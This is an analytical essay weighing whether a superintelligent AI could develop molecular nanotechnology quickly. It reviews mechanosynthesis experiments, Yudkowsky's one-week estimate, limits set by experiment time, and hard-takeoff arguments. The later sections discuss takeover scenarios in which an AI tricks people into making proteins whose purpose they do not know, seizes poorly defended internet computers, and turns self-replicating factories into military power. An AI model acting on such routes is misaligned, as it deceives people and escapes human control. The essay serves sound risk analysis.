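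Cells rely on thermal motion to carry molecules where they are needed, and on water to make proteins fold. But a diamond machine has to resist thermal motion, and it needs a vacuum because its exposed tools would react with water. According to GiveWell, Drexler's route from biological machinery to stiff machines would begin with a kind of 3D printer made of biological molecules and working in solution. Its head would move in steps of about a nanometre and expose chosen sites on a surface, where thermal motion would bring the building material. This printer would be too flexible to place small molecules accurately.

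Richard Jones, then a professor of physics at the University of Sheffield, doubted that the soft machines could ever lead to the hard ones, but he considered the soft route more promising than building with microscopes. Philip Moriarty, a physicist at the University of Nottingham, was more enthusiastic about the microscopes but expected them to work with only a limited range of materials. If both are right, neither route would produce strong nanotechnology, because the soft machines couldn't make hard materials and the hard ones could make only a few things.

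Jones and Drexler also disagreed about why progress had been so slow. Drexler blamed the lack of agreement about whether the technology was feasible and how to develop it. Jones thought the science was simply very difficult, although he estimated that about $150 million over ten years would make the field grow significantly.

*Molecular Self-Assembly* (2006), a chapter in the US National Research Council's review of the government's nanotechnology programme, contains the most careful official assessment. After a workshop with experts in February 2005, the committee considered the kind of manufacturing Drexler proposed separately from ordinary self-assembly. It identified no specific technical error in his calculations, but concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict the range of reactions, error rates, speed or energy efficiency that such systems might eventually achieve. These properties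 account for most of what makes strong nanotechnology remarkable. The committee recommended funding experiments.

The Royal Society, Britain's academy of sciences, was more dismissive and said it had seen no evidence in the peer-reviewed literature that such machines were possible. But it gave the subject only about two pages and relied on the Drexler–Smalley letters, one other paper and the opinion of one chemist.

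### The laboratory record

The xenon atoms that the IBM researchers moved in 1990 rested on the metal surface without bonding strongly to it. Building anything solid with a microscope requires making and breaking strong bonds, which took longer to achieve. Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues (2025), in *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication*, recount how researchers learned to knock chosen hydrogen atoms off silicon with electrons from the microscope's tip. Others then let a gas react with the exposed spots to make transistors that depend on a single added atom. This method is impressively accurate, but it isn't mechanosynthesis, because an electric current breaks the bonds and the new atoms arrive at random from the gas. In 2003, though, Oyabu and colleagues removed single silicon atoms from a surface using only mechanical force.

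Diamond, the material Drexler wanted most, was much harder to work with. Moriarty had criticised the plans for diamond mechanosynthesis in a debate in 2004, and then led the only experimental team in Freitas and Merkle's project to carry them out. He later said that his team worked on diamond for ten months, beginning in 2008, and got only a few poorly resolved images. The end of a microscope tip often loses its shape during an experiment. On silicon, a voltage pulse or a push into the surface restores it, but diamond is too hard for that, so the team had to repair the tip on a metal sample and then return it to the diamond. They moved to silicon, where they used a tip to flip a tiny mechanical switch.

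Freitas and Merkle had expected their project to be assembling complex structures, with many tools working in parallel, by 2023. That year Moriarty wrote that nobody had yet used a scanning probe to assemble even a rudimentary three-dimensional structure.

Since then, a company in Ottawa called CBN Nano Technologies has got further. *Frontiers of Longevity Science*, an online announcement by one of the company's scientists, traces it to Nanofactory Corporation, which the Canadian Bank Note Company bought in 2017. Freitas and Merkle have co-written some of its papers. *Molecular Tools for Non-Planar Surface Chemistry* (2025), its first experimental preprint, describes molecules that sit on silicon and, once activated, present a carbon atom with two hydrogens for use as building material.

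Barrera and colleagues, also at CBN, then found a way around the unreliable tip. An ordinary scanning tunnelling microscope has a sharp tip and a flat sample. They gave theirs a tip that ends in a flat silicon crystal, and scattered tall, narrow molecules over the sample. Each molecule acts as a sharp tip of known structure and produces an image of the crystal above it. It can also react with the crystal, which is the surface being built on. When a molecule is used up, the researchers can move to another and use it to check what the last one did to the crystal.

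In their main experiment, the molecule ends in a pair of carbon atoms capped with an iodine atom. The researchers removed the cap with a voltage, which left the carbon highly reactive. They lined the carbon up with one hydrogen atom on the crystal, set the voltage to zero, and brought the two together. According to their calculations, an energy barrier of about 1.2 electronvolts at first holds the hydrogen in place, far more than heat could overcome in such a cold instrument. As the gap closes, the barrier shrinks to zero and the hydrogen moves to the carbon. The transfer worked in 27 of 28 trials.

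Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026), in *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, used the same kind of molecule to add atoms. They removed two hydrogen atoms from the crystal, pressed the carbon pair against the gap and pulled back, leaving the pair on the silicon. They repeated this to make an X from nine pairs. They also pressed a fresh pair onto one already in place, producing a chain of four carbon atoms, a small first step towards building upwards from the surface. The identification depends on comparing microscope images with simulated ones, and the real image lacks one feature of the simulated chain, which they attribute to limited resolution.

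In *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026) worked on silicon without the hydrogen. Their results and those of Cowie and colleagues give a fair idea of how reliable mechanosynthesis now is.

| Operation | Temperature | Successes | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add a carbon pair to bare silicon | 4 K | 107 of 197 (54%) | Blue and colleagues |
| Add a carbon pair to a prepared gap in hydrogen-capped silicon | 4 K | 184 of 197 (93%) | Cowie and colleagues |
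| Add another pair next to it | 4 K | 71 of 73 (97%) | Cowie and colleagues |
| Extend one of the two pairs to four atoms | 4 K | 45 of 49 (92%) | Cowie and colleagues |
| Extend the remaining pair to four atoms | 4 K | 27 of 32 (84%) | Cowie and colleagues |
| Remove a silicon atom with a redesigned tool | 4 K | 63 of 63 | Blue and colleagues |
| Remove a silicon atom with a redesigned tool | 77 K | 100 of 100 | Blue and colleagues |

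On bare silicon, Smalley's prediction was close to right. The tool left its carbon behind only about half the time, and in many other cases it tore out a silicon atom. The researchers then changed the conditions, as Drexler had recommended. When they covered everything except the target with hydrogen, the yield rose to 93%. The redesigned tool, which has shorter legs and carbon in place of its one germanium atom, removed silicon every time. *Mechanosynthesis*, a sympathetic essay, treats the CBN results as the beginning of an experimental answer to the Drexler–Smalley dispute. That seems right for these particular reactions, but there are still very few of them.

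Theory was a poor guide to which reactions would work. In Cowie and colleagues' experiment, when the tool pulled back, either its bond to the carbon or the carbon's new bond to the silicon could break. They calculated that the strengths of the two bonds were within about 1% of each other and that the new bond was slightly weaker, so the transfer should have failed. In practice, the tool's bond usually broke first, leaving the carbon on the silicon.

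A nanofactory would need far better reliability. Cowie and colleagues' attempts failed 24 times out of 351, or about 7%, which is roughly seven million times the error rate that Drexler allowed for even a minimal device. At that rate, a structure that takes ten steps would come out right about half the time, and one that takes a hundred steps about once in 1,200 attempts. All hundred attempts at 77 K succeeded, but that is compatible with a true failure rate of up to 3%. Demonstrating Drexler's one in 10<sup>8</sup> would take about 300 million trials without a failure. Correcting mistakes would help, and Blue and colleagues did remove a misplaced silicon atom.

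The cold also makes the task easier. By the formula for thermal wandering, cooling a device from room temperature to 77 K halves its wandering, and cooling it to 4 K reduces it by a factor of up to nine. The work is slow because the researchers approach in tiny steps and take a new image after each. Even if they could make one transfer a minute, placing the four million atoms of Drexler's robot arm two at a time would take nearly four years.

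All these results come from preprints by one company that has filed patents on the work and hopes to sell the technology. They need confirmation from other laboratories.

### Forbidden, far off, or no better than biology

Nobody has shown that physics forbids strong nanotechnology, and the CBN experiments make a general prohibition on mechanosynthesis hard to defend. But there may still be no set of reliable reactions that can make the tools and arms that carry them out. Chemists currently make CBN's tools by ordinary synthesis and deposit them from a vapour, and none of the reactions in the table could make another tool. A short list of reactions could be enough if it contained the right ones, since cells make all their enzymes with essentially one kind of bond.

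Many people who think the technology is possible expect it to take a long time. In 2015 GiveWell, working for its Open Philanthropy Project, found no scientific consensus on feasibility and gave no probability, though the experts it interviewed generally considered some form plausible. Drexler and Phoenix told it that a version powerful enough to change society might take less than a decade, given substantial investment and agreement on how to proceed. Moriarty, Jones and the scientist Adam Marblestone expected it to take longer. A computational physicist who corresponded with Moriarty in 2023 guessed that nanofactories were at least sixty years away at the current rate of research, if they were possible at all. CBN has since done some of what looked out of reach then, but on silicon and with a few hundred atoms.

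The remaining possibility is that programmable molecular machines will work but will be no better than improved biology. Estimates of feasibility therefore depend heavily on what the machines are supposed to do. The same physicist gave nanofactories made of diamond-like materials at most a 10% chance, but thought it over 95% likely that *some* self-replicating machine could be more impressive than bacteria.

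Another analyst with a relevant doctorate broke the question into stages in 2022. He gave a 50% chance that complex, stiff molecular machinery could work in a vacuum. If it could, he gave a 10–50% chance that it could also make a wide range of excellent products for $1,000 per kilogram or less, producing at least its own weight every three days. Multiplying the two gives a 5–25% chance of both. He guessed a 20–70% chance that any technology with roughly those abilities was feasible, including ones less like Drexler's, and if so, his median date for it was 2110. He stressed that these numbers were rough and unstable.

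The CBN results are a reason to raise the 50% estimate somewhat, because they show that stiff tools can make chosen bonds in a vacuum. They hardly affect the 10–50% estimate, which concerns speed, cost and variety. The argument about AI depends mainly on those three factors.

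## Whether an AI could develop it quickly

Drexler published his first paper on molecular machinery in 1981, and 45 years later the leading laboratory can place a few hundred atoms. According to the speed premise, a sufficiently capable AI would get from there to strong nanotechnology in days to months. Its defenders believe this mainly because they expect the AI to think much faster than people and to learn much more from the same data, so that it needs fewer experiments.

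### The one-week estimate

The best-known version of the claim is in Yudkowsky's chapter *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, in *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), edited by Nick Bostrom and Milan Ćirković. Yudkowsky starts by noting that neurons fire at most about 1,000 times a second and that their signals travel at half a millionth of the speed of light. Each operation of a synapse, the junction between two neurons, also uses over a million times the least energy that physics allows. He concludes that a device no larger than a brain could in principle think a million times as fast, doing a year of thinking in 31 seconds.

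Yudkowsky calls it a failure of imagination to think that such a mind would still have to wait for human hands. He asks us to picture a human civilization locked in a box, able to affect the outside world only through mechanical arms that move a few thousandths of a millimetre per second. The people in the box would put all their ingenuity into finding the shortest route to faster arms. Drexler's robot arm, at a million operations per second, would suit a mind a million times faster than ours, which would experience about one operation per second.

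Yudkowsky then outlines one possible route. The AI works out how to design proteins that do particular jobs, and gets people to make them without knowing what they are for. The proteins assemble into a crude device that builds things according to instructions, rather like a ribosome. The AI uses this device to make better tools, and uses those to make still better ones, until it has strong nanotechnology.

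He puts the time at about a week from the moment the AI can solve the protein folding problem. At a millionfold speedup, a week would feel like seven million days, or about 19,200 years. (Yudkowsky gives 19,500, apparently because he rounded the length of a subjective year down to 31 seconds.)

A physical limit on how fast a mind could run is a poor guide to how fast the first superintelligence will run. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, put the likely speedup on existing hardware at 10,000 times or more in *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, a page in the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. At that speed, a week would feel like about 190 years, which is a hundredth of the figure in the chapter but still longer than the time since the periodic table was introduced.

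The weak point of the estimate is the time spent waiting for laboratories. The fastest commercial laboratories that Yudkowsky mentions needed three days to fill an order, so the AI could place only two orders in a week. It could correct its mistakes once, after seeing how the first batch of proteins behaved, and everything after that would have to work.

How likely this is depends on the number of parts. Suppose the AI's first device needed 55 proteins, like a bacterial ribosome, and each had a 90% chance of working as designed. The chance that all 55 would work is about 0.3%. If each had a 99% chance, it would be 58%. The one-week estimate therefore assumes that the AI can predict, almost without error, how molecules nobody has ever made will behave.

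Yudkowsky acknowledges that the scenario is speculative. He introduces it with a warning about the conjunction fallacy, the tendency to find a story more believable when it has more details, although each detail makes it less probable. He also says that the AI would take another route if this one were blocked. If three routes each had a one in three chance of working, and their failures were unrelated, at least one would work about 70% of the time. But the failures might well be related, because an AI that can't predict how untested molecules behave would have the same trouble on every route.

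### Learning from very little data

Yudkowsky made the case for near-perfect prediction in a short story, *That Alien Message* (2008). It is set on an Earth where the average IQ is 140 and one person in a thousand is as clever as Einstein. The stars begin to flicker at one bit per second. The flickering stops after about a month and a half, or some four million bits. People work out that the bits form a picture, and eventually that it shows objects in five-dimensional space. More pictures arrive, one every ten years, and physicists use them to infer the laws of motion in the senders' universe.

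The senders are not very intelligent, and they are running our universe as a simulation. Over many generations, which take three days in the senders' time, humanity learns their psychology, gets access to their version of the Internet, solves their version of protein folding and tricks one of them into helping to make the first nanomachines.

Yudkowsky's moral is that even Einstein came nowhere near using his data efficiently. He writes that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame, though it might still think Newton's theory more likely.

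The story is fiction, and the physicists succeed because Yudkowsky wrote it that way. It also assumes a much larger speedup than the chapter does. Three days for the senders are half a billion years for humanity, a speedup of about 60 billion times. Humanity has ten years to study each frame, while a single mind running a million times faster than ours would have about nine hours between the frames of an ordinary video.

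The claim about the apple is modest if read carefully, and it gives little support to the argument about nanotechnology. The AI might think of general relativity, but it could not confirm the theory from the webcam frames. Near the Earth's surface, Einstein's corrections to Newton come to roughly one part in a billion, and a webcam can locate an apple to perhaps one part in a thousand. An engineer has to know which of several plausible reactions will actually happen, not just have the right one on a list.

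Yudkowsky himself states two theoretical limits. On average, one bit of data can eliminate at most half of the remaining possibilities, and it gives no information about a quantity it isn't correlated with. Under the first limit, twenty well-chosen bits could pick one design out of a million, so the amount of data is rarely the obstacle. The second limit matters more, because millions of chemistry papers contain very few measurements of what happens when a tool presses a carbon atom against a particular spot on a surface.

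Still, those papers are relevant, because the same laws of quantum mechanics govern all chemical reactions. Physicists have known these laws for about a century, and in principle an AI could use them to calculate the result of any reaction without doing the experiment. This makes chemistry different from guessing how many fingers someone is holding behind their back, a comparison one critic of the story has used, because no amount of thought reveals the number of fingers. But solving the equations of quantum mechanics takes an enormous amount of computation.

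### The cost of calculating instead of testing

Electrons repel each other, so the motion of each one depends on all the others. The amount of computation needed for an exact calculation therefore grows exponentially with the number of electrons. Chemists use approximations, and the more accurate ones require much more computation.

The most popular method is *density functional theory*. It calculates how densely electrons fill each region of space, and uses an approximate formula for how they avoid one another. The computation required grows roughly as *n*<sup>3</sup>, where *n* is the size of the system. A more accurate method, which chemists often treat as the standard for checking others, calculates the joint motions of two and three electrons. The computation it requires grows as *n*<sup>7</sup>.

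Suppose, for the sake of comparison, that both methods need an hour for ten atoms. Larger systems would then take this long:

| Atoms | Cost grows as *n*<sup>3</sup> | Cost grows as *n*<sup>7</sup> |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| 20 | 8 hours | 5 days |
| 100 | 6 weeks | 1,100 years |
| 1,000 | 114 years | 11 billion years |

A computer a million times faster could handle 1,000 atoms in an hour with the method that needs less computation, but only 72 with the more accurate one.

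A fast mind has no advantage here unless its computers are faster too. During Yudkowsky's week, the AI would have 19,200 years to think, but its simulations would have only seven days to run. A calculation that takes an hour would seem to the AI to take more than a century. With the *n*<sup>7</sup> method, a machine that can handle ten atoms in an hour can handle about 21 in a week. More machines would let the AI study more molecules at once, but not larger ones, unless the machines could share the work of a single calculation.

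Accuracy matters because the speed of a reaction depends exponentially on the energy barrier *E* that the atoms must cross. It is proportional to

e<sup>−*E*/*k*<sub>B</sub>*T*</sup>,

with *k*<sub>B</sub> and *T* as before. Density functional theory often gets barriers wrong by 0.1 electronvolts or more. At room temperature, an error of that size changes the predicted speed by a factor of about 50. At 77 K, the warmer of the two temperatures in the recent mechanosynthesis experiments, it changes it by a factor of more than three million. Cowie and colleagues' calculation, for example, picked the wrong bond to break.

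The head of a company trying to build Drexler's machines has cited such failures to argue that simulation cannot replace laboratory work. In his experience, calculations that take days or weeks still disagree with laboratory results. He adds that training a better model for these reactions would require accurate data, which would take years of experiments to collect, however intelligent the experimenter.

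This is a strong argument, but it overstates the difficulty. A designer needs the most accurate method only for the part of a machine where the reaction happens. Drexler's arm has four million atoms, but only a few dozen near the tip take part in the reaction, and mechanical models that need much less computation can describe the stiff parts behind them. Electrons far apart hardly affect each other, so newer versions of the accurate method skip most of the long-range terms, and their computing time grows much more slowly than *n*<sup>7</sup>. A large and reliable quantum computer could reduce the computing time further, though nobody has built one.

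A designer can also avoid reactions that are hard to predict. Even a rough calculation can show which of two bonds will break if their strengths differ by a factor of two, but if they differ by 1%, the calculation would have to be extraordinarily good. An intelligent designer would look for reactions with large differences, and a very intelligent one might find enough of them. Whether enough exist is Smalley's old question of how many reliable reactions there are.

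### Experiments that thinking cannot hasten

Suppose that design takes up 90% of a project and experiments the other 10%. Even if the design work took no time at all, the experiments would remain, and the project would finish only ten times sooner. In general, if experiments take a share *e* of the time and thinking becomes *k* times faster, the whole project becomes faster by a factor of

1 / (*e* + (1 − *e*) / *k*).

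Computer scientists know this as Amdahl's law. For a project that would take people ten years, it gives these times:

| Speed of thought | Design | Experiments | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 9 years | 1 year | 10 years |
| 10 times faster | 11 months | 1 year | 1.9 years |
| 100 times faster | 33 days | 1 year | 1.1 years |
| 1,000,000 times faster | 5 minutes | 1 year | 1 year |

Speeding up thought a hundredfold gives almost all the benefit that faster thought can provide. To finish in a week, the AI would also have to run the experiments about fifty times as fast as people would. The 10% share of time assigned to experiments is made up, and it is probably too low for mechanosynthesis. If experiments took half the time, infinitely fast thought would only double the speed of the project.

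Yudkowsky and Soares accept the principle. On another page of their supplement, *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, they imagine a three-hour shopping trip with two hours of travel on horseback. A car ten times faster than the horse reduces the trip to 72 minutes, because choosing the groceries still takes an hour. They agree that for a very fast mind, waiting for results is likely to become the bottleneck. But they argue that an intelligent AI would work on the bottleneck itself. It could

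- realise that earlier observations already contain the answer,
- find a quicker test that is just as reliable,
- run many cheap and unreliable tests at the same time,
- combine several tests in one and untangle the results by thinking,
- build equipment that does experiments faster,
- make a device that will work whichever way the uncertain question turns out.

People already rely more on thinking ahead when testing is expensive. Programmers try things constantly because a failed attempt wastes little time or money, while the engineers of a space probe think for years to get it right before launch. The comparison is fair but limited, because space engineers work with materials whose behaviour is thoroughly understood and test the parts on the ground for years before using them in space.

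Yudkowsky and Soares also cite the Human Genome Project, which finished two years ahead of its fifteen-year schedule because better methods let it map most of the genome in the last two years. On those figures, the work went at least five times faster in those two years than in the first eleven. The example shows how much researchers can gain from better tools, but also how long the improvement can take, since the fast methods were available only after about eleven years.

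Their other example is general relativity. They write that it took eight years to confirm Einstein's theory, until the eclipse of 1919, and that the delay held up no real progress because the theory already explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit. The eight years run from 1911, when Einstein first calculated how far the sun would bend starlight. His first answer was half the correct value. He corrected it in 1915 by thinking harder, without any new measurement of starlight, which supports Yudkowsky and Soares rather well. But gravity is an unusually favourable case, since one set of equations covers everything and a person can solve the important examples by hand. The equations of chemistry are also known, but it is hard to work out what they imply.

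An AI with plenty of money can run thousands of experiments in parallel, so the total number may not matter very much. But an experiment that depends on an earlier result has to wait for that result. If the work needs *R* rounds in sequence and each takes a time *t*, it will take at least *R* × *t*. If each round takes three days, there is time for two rounds in a week, about thirty in three months, and about 240 in two years.

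An AI could greatly reduce *t*. Most of the delay in a laboratory comes from shipping, staffing and slow equipment, and very little from the molecules, which react in far less than a millionth of a second. If a round took an hour, 168 rounds would fit in a week. Yudkowsky is right that no law of nature forbids this. But somebody would first have to build the fast laboratory with slow tools. Each new generation of tools may also fail in ways that nobody could have observed with the previous one, which would add to *R*.

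### What AI has done so far

In his 2008 chapter, Yudkowsky imagined an AI reaching nanotechnology about a week after it could solve the protein folding problem. AI has since largely solved one part of that problem, predicting the shape of a given protein. In 2020, DeepMind's program AlphaFold predicted the shapes of most proteins in an international competition about as accurately as laboratory methods measure them. Two of its creators shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with David Baker, who designs new proteins.

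AlphaFold weakens an argument that critics of Yudkowsky's scenario made for years, that simulating molecules takes too much computation. Calculating how a protein folds from the motions of its atoms requires steps of about a millionth of a billionth of a second. Many proteins take thousandths of a second to fold, so the simulation needs about a trillion steps. AlphaFold avoided this calculation by learning the pattern that connects sequences with shapes.

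AlphaFold learned to predict protein structures from about 170,000 examples, which experimenters had measured one by one and collected in a public archive since 1971. Finding this shortcut therefore took half a century of laboratory work. Mechanosynthesis has no comparable archive, and its published record consists of a few hundred attempts at a handful of reactions.

AlphaFold did not lead to nanotechnology, which is not very surprising. The scenario in Yudkowsky's chapter requires an AI that can design proteins to perform specific functions together, while AlphaFold only predicts the shape of a given chain. AlphaFold is also a narrow program that makes no plans of its own. Its success shows that protein folding was not the last major obstacle to nanotechnology, but provides little evidence about what a superintelligence could do with the same ability.

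Design has since improved quickly. In *Zero-shot antibody design in a 24-well plate* (2025), the company Chai Discovery described an AI model that designs antibodies, proteins that stick to a chosen target. The researchers tried up to twenty designs for each of 52 targets. About 16% of the designs worked, and half the targets had at least one working design. This took a single round, which lasted less than two weeks from design to result. Earlier computational methods had needed far more attempts.

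This is impressive, and someone writing in 2008 might have thought it was decades away. But if each part had a 50% chance of working, a machine with five such parts would have all five working after one round only about 3% of the time. Sticking to a target is one of the simpler things a protein can do. Moving other molecules into place and joining them in a programmed order is much harder, and the researchers did not attempt it.

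Researchers have made similar progress in predicting chemical reactions. *The Open Molecules 2025 (OMol25) Dataset, Evaluations, and Models* (Levine et al., 2025) presented over 100 million density functional calculations, which took about six billion hours of processor time. A program trained on them, called a *learned force field*, can estimate the forces between atoms thousands of times faster than the original method, which was already relatively fast, but it reproduces that method's errors.

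In *Accurate and scalable exchange-correlation with deep learning* (2025), Luise, Huang and colleagues used slow, highly accurate calculations on small molecules to train a better formula for density functional theory. The formula predicted the energy needed to pull small molecules apart about as accurately as the slow methods, in roughly the time ordinary density functional theory takes. This partly answers the objection that a better model would have no data to learn from, because the best calculations can replace experiments for small groups of atoms. It is much less clear that the formula would work on a surface where bonds are half broken, and experimenters would have to check.

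Automated laboratories could shorten each round of experiments. In 2023 a group at Berkeley reported that its A-Lab, where AI directs robots that mix and heat powders, had made 41 new inorganic compounds in 17 days. Leeman and colleagues re-examined the data in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (2024) and concluded that none of the compounds was new and that the software had misinterpreted many of the results.

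In February 2026 OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported a more successful example. The model GPT-5 planned experiments for an automated laboratory to make a protein more cheaply. It tested over 36,000 mixtures in six rounds and cut the cost by about 40%. This shows how an AI can replace a long series of experiments with a few very large rounds. But the task suited that approach, because it consisted of adjusting the amounts in a known recipe, and each mixture could be tested without waiting for the others.

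A more recent claim is harder to judge. In September 2026, Reuters reported that Anthropic credited its AI model Claude with helping to find a previously unknown set of enzymes (*Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system*). *The New York Times* then asked in a headline, *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). A research group in Copenhagen says it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude. If so, the discovery depended on several years of human laboratory work, and we can't infer from the time Claude spent on it how long an AI would have needed from the beginning.

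### How long it might take

Yudkowsky and Soares still expect a superintelligence to develop nanotechnology quickly. In *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis* they describe the problem as mostly a matter of thinking, and they don't expect testing to take very long. They no longer give a figure like the one week given in 2008. They say the guess "isn't critical" to their book, whose takeover story doesn't rely on it.

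They argue in part that the fact that something hasn't evolved is weak evidence that it is hard to build. Evolution can only add one small change after another, and each has to be useful immediately. If an improvement needs five genes together, and each is present in a tenth of the population, only one individual in 100,000 will have all five. An engineer can put the five parts together directly. There may therefore be fairly simple molecular machines that evolution has never come close to producing.

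That is a good reason to expect undiscovered designs, but a design still has to pass its first tests. Yudkowsky and Soares say of an artificial red blood cell that Freitas designed on paper that a first attempt at something so new and complex is almost certain to go wrong somewhere. The same must apply to an AI's first attempts, even if it makes fewer mistakes than Freitas.

Others who expect very powerful AI allow more time. The forecaster Ajeya Cotra expects a vast population of superhuman AIs to develop technologies such as molecular nanotechnology "a year or two" into the process. The research organisation Epoch AI quotes her in *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) and asks where such figures come from. It finds that people have thought carefully about how capable AIs might become, but have hardly ever worked out how difficult a particular technology would be for them to develop.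 It proposes that someone choose one technology, state how many AIs there are, how fast they think and what equipment they control, and then estimate how long development would take. The only public example Epoch AI could name is Damon Binder's work on solar power, which calculated that an economy with abundant robot labour could double its energy system in weeks.

Nobody has published such an estimate for strong nanotechnology. The head of the nanotechnology company expects it to take years of laboratory work, whether people or machines do it. An AI researcher who debated him thought that 10,000 of the cleverest people, given a billion years to think but almost no experiments, might have a 40% chance of getting it right the first time. The company head thought they would have no chance. Both were guessing, and they would most need to know how many rounds of experiment the work requires.

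On present evidence, a week looks very unlikely, because it leaves time for only one or two corrections unless the AI already has a laboratory much faster than any that exists. Several months would be more believable for a superintelligence that controlled many automated laboratories and had good models of the relevant chemistry, though the work would still have to go unusually smoothly. A few years is considerably more plausible. Drexler and Phoenix thought people might manage it in under a decade with enough money and agreement, and an AI that did most of the thinking almost instantly could plausibly cut a large part of that time.

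## How nanotechnology supports a hard takeoff

Strong nanotechnology could put an AI far ahead of everyone else even if the technology took years to develop. Once one nanofactory worked, it could build more, and by Drexler's figures their number would double in less than three hours. The argument for a hard takeoff depends on this rapid multiplication as well as on rapid development.

### Speed and concentration

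Yudkowsky stated his claim most directly in December 2008, during his debate with the economist Robin Hanson. He expected AI to make a fast, local jump in ability, meaning one that took "weeks or hours rather than years or decades" and happened inside one project. Most critics disputed the speed, but Hanson mainly disputed that the jump would be local. A jump could be fast without being local, or local without being fast. AIs all over the world might improve enormously in a month by sharing what they learn, which would leave no project in charge, or one company might pull steadily ahead of the others over twenty years.

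Bostrom classified takeoffs by speed alone in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). As *Superintelligence 6*, part of an online reading group on the book, explains, a fast takeoff takes minutes to days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. (A takeoff of three weeks falls between two of these classes.) Bostrom thought a slow takeoff less likely than the others. He also offered a formula:

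rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance.

Optimization power is the amount of skilled effort put into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how much effort each further improvement takes. An AI that works on improving itself adds more optimization power as it gets smarter. The formula helps to organise the question, but we can't use it to calculate the speed of a takeoff without estimates of both quantities.

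Yudkowsky thought that a self-improving AI's ability would either stall or explode. In *Sustained Strong Recursion*, a post from the same debate, he explains this by contrasting two equations. If outsiders improve a system, its ability *y* follows some function of time, *y* = *F*(*t*). If the system improves itself, its growth rate depends on its current ability, d*y*/d*t* = *F*(*y*), much as savings grow faster when the owner reinvests the interest. He granted that most AIs would stall. For example, a compiler, which translates code into machine instructions, can make itself faster by translating its own code, but only once. He thought that growth at a pace people could follow would require improvements to become harder at exactly the right rate. Hanson replied that it was an open question which AIs, if any, would grow in this way.

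Even explosive growth can take years. Suppose that ability, *y*, starts at 1 and grows according to d*y*/d*t* = *m* × *y*<sup>1.5</sup>. In this model, ability becomes infinite in a finite time. If it initially grows at a rate of 50% a year, it takes nearly four years to increase a thousandfold, compared with nearly four days if the initial rate is 50% a day. So we can't tell whether the takeoff will be hard from the shape of the curve without also estimating *m*.

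Yudkowsky expected self-improvement to take a short time because computers are fast. He calculated that a 2008 processor could perform about 10<sup>15</sup> sequential steps in a week and about 10<sup>19</sup> in a century. He thought it would be a coincidence if the number of steps needed for self-improvement fell in that narrow range. This argument would be persuasive if an AI needed only processor steps, but the AI may also have to wait for new chips, experiments and, at the beginning, people.

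Yudkowsky added that his argument did not need a one-week takeoff and that two years would be enough. Hanson answered that if the AI became visible after one year, the world might have another year to destroy it. Yudkowsky thought that keeping a project secure for two years would be difficult but "hardly unheard-of".

### What nanotechnology contributes

In the 2008 statement, Yudkowsky includes nanotechnology in his definition of "FOOM". He describes an AI far smarter than anything else around that could quickly produce advances that would take people decades. He writes that these would probably include full-scale nanotechnology, again by way of proteins made to order. On this definition, the arrival of nanotechnology is a sign that a takeoff has happened.

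The argument from nanotechnology is circular if it says that the takeoff will be hard because the AI will have nanotechnology within days, and that the AI will have nanotechnology within days because the takeoff will be hard. To avoid this, the estimate of how long the AI would need to develop nanotechnology has to come from chemistry and laboratory work.

Nanotechnology could also speed up a takeoff by providing more efficient computers. Drexler's designs would run 10<sup>16</sup> instructions per second per watt. Today's best AI chips perform very roughly 2 × 10<sup>12</sup> operations per second per watt, which is lower by a factor of about 5,000, though the two kinds of operation are not the same. If chips became twice as efficient every two years, the industry would need about 25 years to close that gap. An AI that switched to Drexler's designs all at once could run thousands of copies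 of itself on the power that one copy used before.

Nanotechnology helps only with the later part of the takeoff, because the AI would first have to develop it on computers that people had made. Yudkowsky thought the AI might get a large increase in computing power much sooner by taking over poorly defended machines on the Internet.

Nanotechnology matters most to the wider argument because it would give an AI physical power. A brilliant AI might still control only its own computers. With factories that copy themselves, it could turn a lead in thinking into a lead in machines, energy and weapons. Yudkowsky's essay about nanotechnology without superintelligence examines how such a lead might grow.

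### The race in *Total Nano Domination*

In *Total Nano Domination* (27 November 2008), Yudkowsky starts by asking why no country has used computers to take over the world. People have long used computers to design better computers, so one might have expected a country's lead to grow. He thinks part of the explanation is trade, because a group can compound only the improvements that it makes and uses itself. Douglas Engelbart, a pioneer of interactive computing, could write better software, but he had to buy his chips from Intel and his electricity from a power company, and he could not improve the chips or make the electricity cheaper.

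A nanofactory could remove this dependence. The atoms around it would be "an unlimited supply of perfectly machined spare parts", and it could make solar cells for energy. Its owners could use it to build a better factory, use that factory to build an even better one, and keep all the gains.

Yudkowsky then imagines a hundred groups racing to build self-replicating machines. One group succeeds a week before the others, and its machines could cover the Earth in two days, a figure he takes from Freitas. He argues that this lead might not be enough to win, because replicators are not weapons. The group would still have to design fusion bombs, surveillance bacteria or some other means of governing, and a week might be much too short for that.

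Self-replication also comes in degrees. A machine might make 25%, 90% or 99% of itself and still need "one last expensive computer chip". Suppose 25 countries are racing and sharing some of their results. By the time one of them has machines that can copy themselves from whatever materials are around them, many others have machines that can copy themselves from prepared chemicals. All of them still have their old weapons, including nuclear missiles, so none gets a sudden military advantage. One reader of the essay added that the surroundings matter too, and was more than 90% confident that the first complete replicator would work only under carefully controlled conditions.

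Yudkowsky takes gradual development seriously mainly because design is difficult. He thought Drexler's assumptions in *Nanosystems* were properly cautious except for one, that a broken component fails immediately, visibly and without side effects. Real faults are often hidden, and may damage something else before anyone finds them. Yudkowsky points out that people control every bit in a computer and still need millions of programmers to make computers do what they want. This is a good objection, but it also counts against his own estimate of a week for developing nanotechnology, because an AI would need more rounds of testing to find the hidden faults in its first machines.

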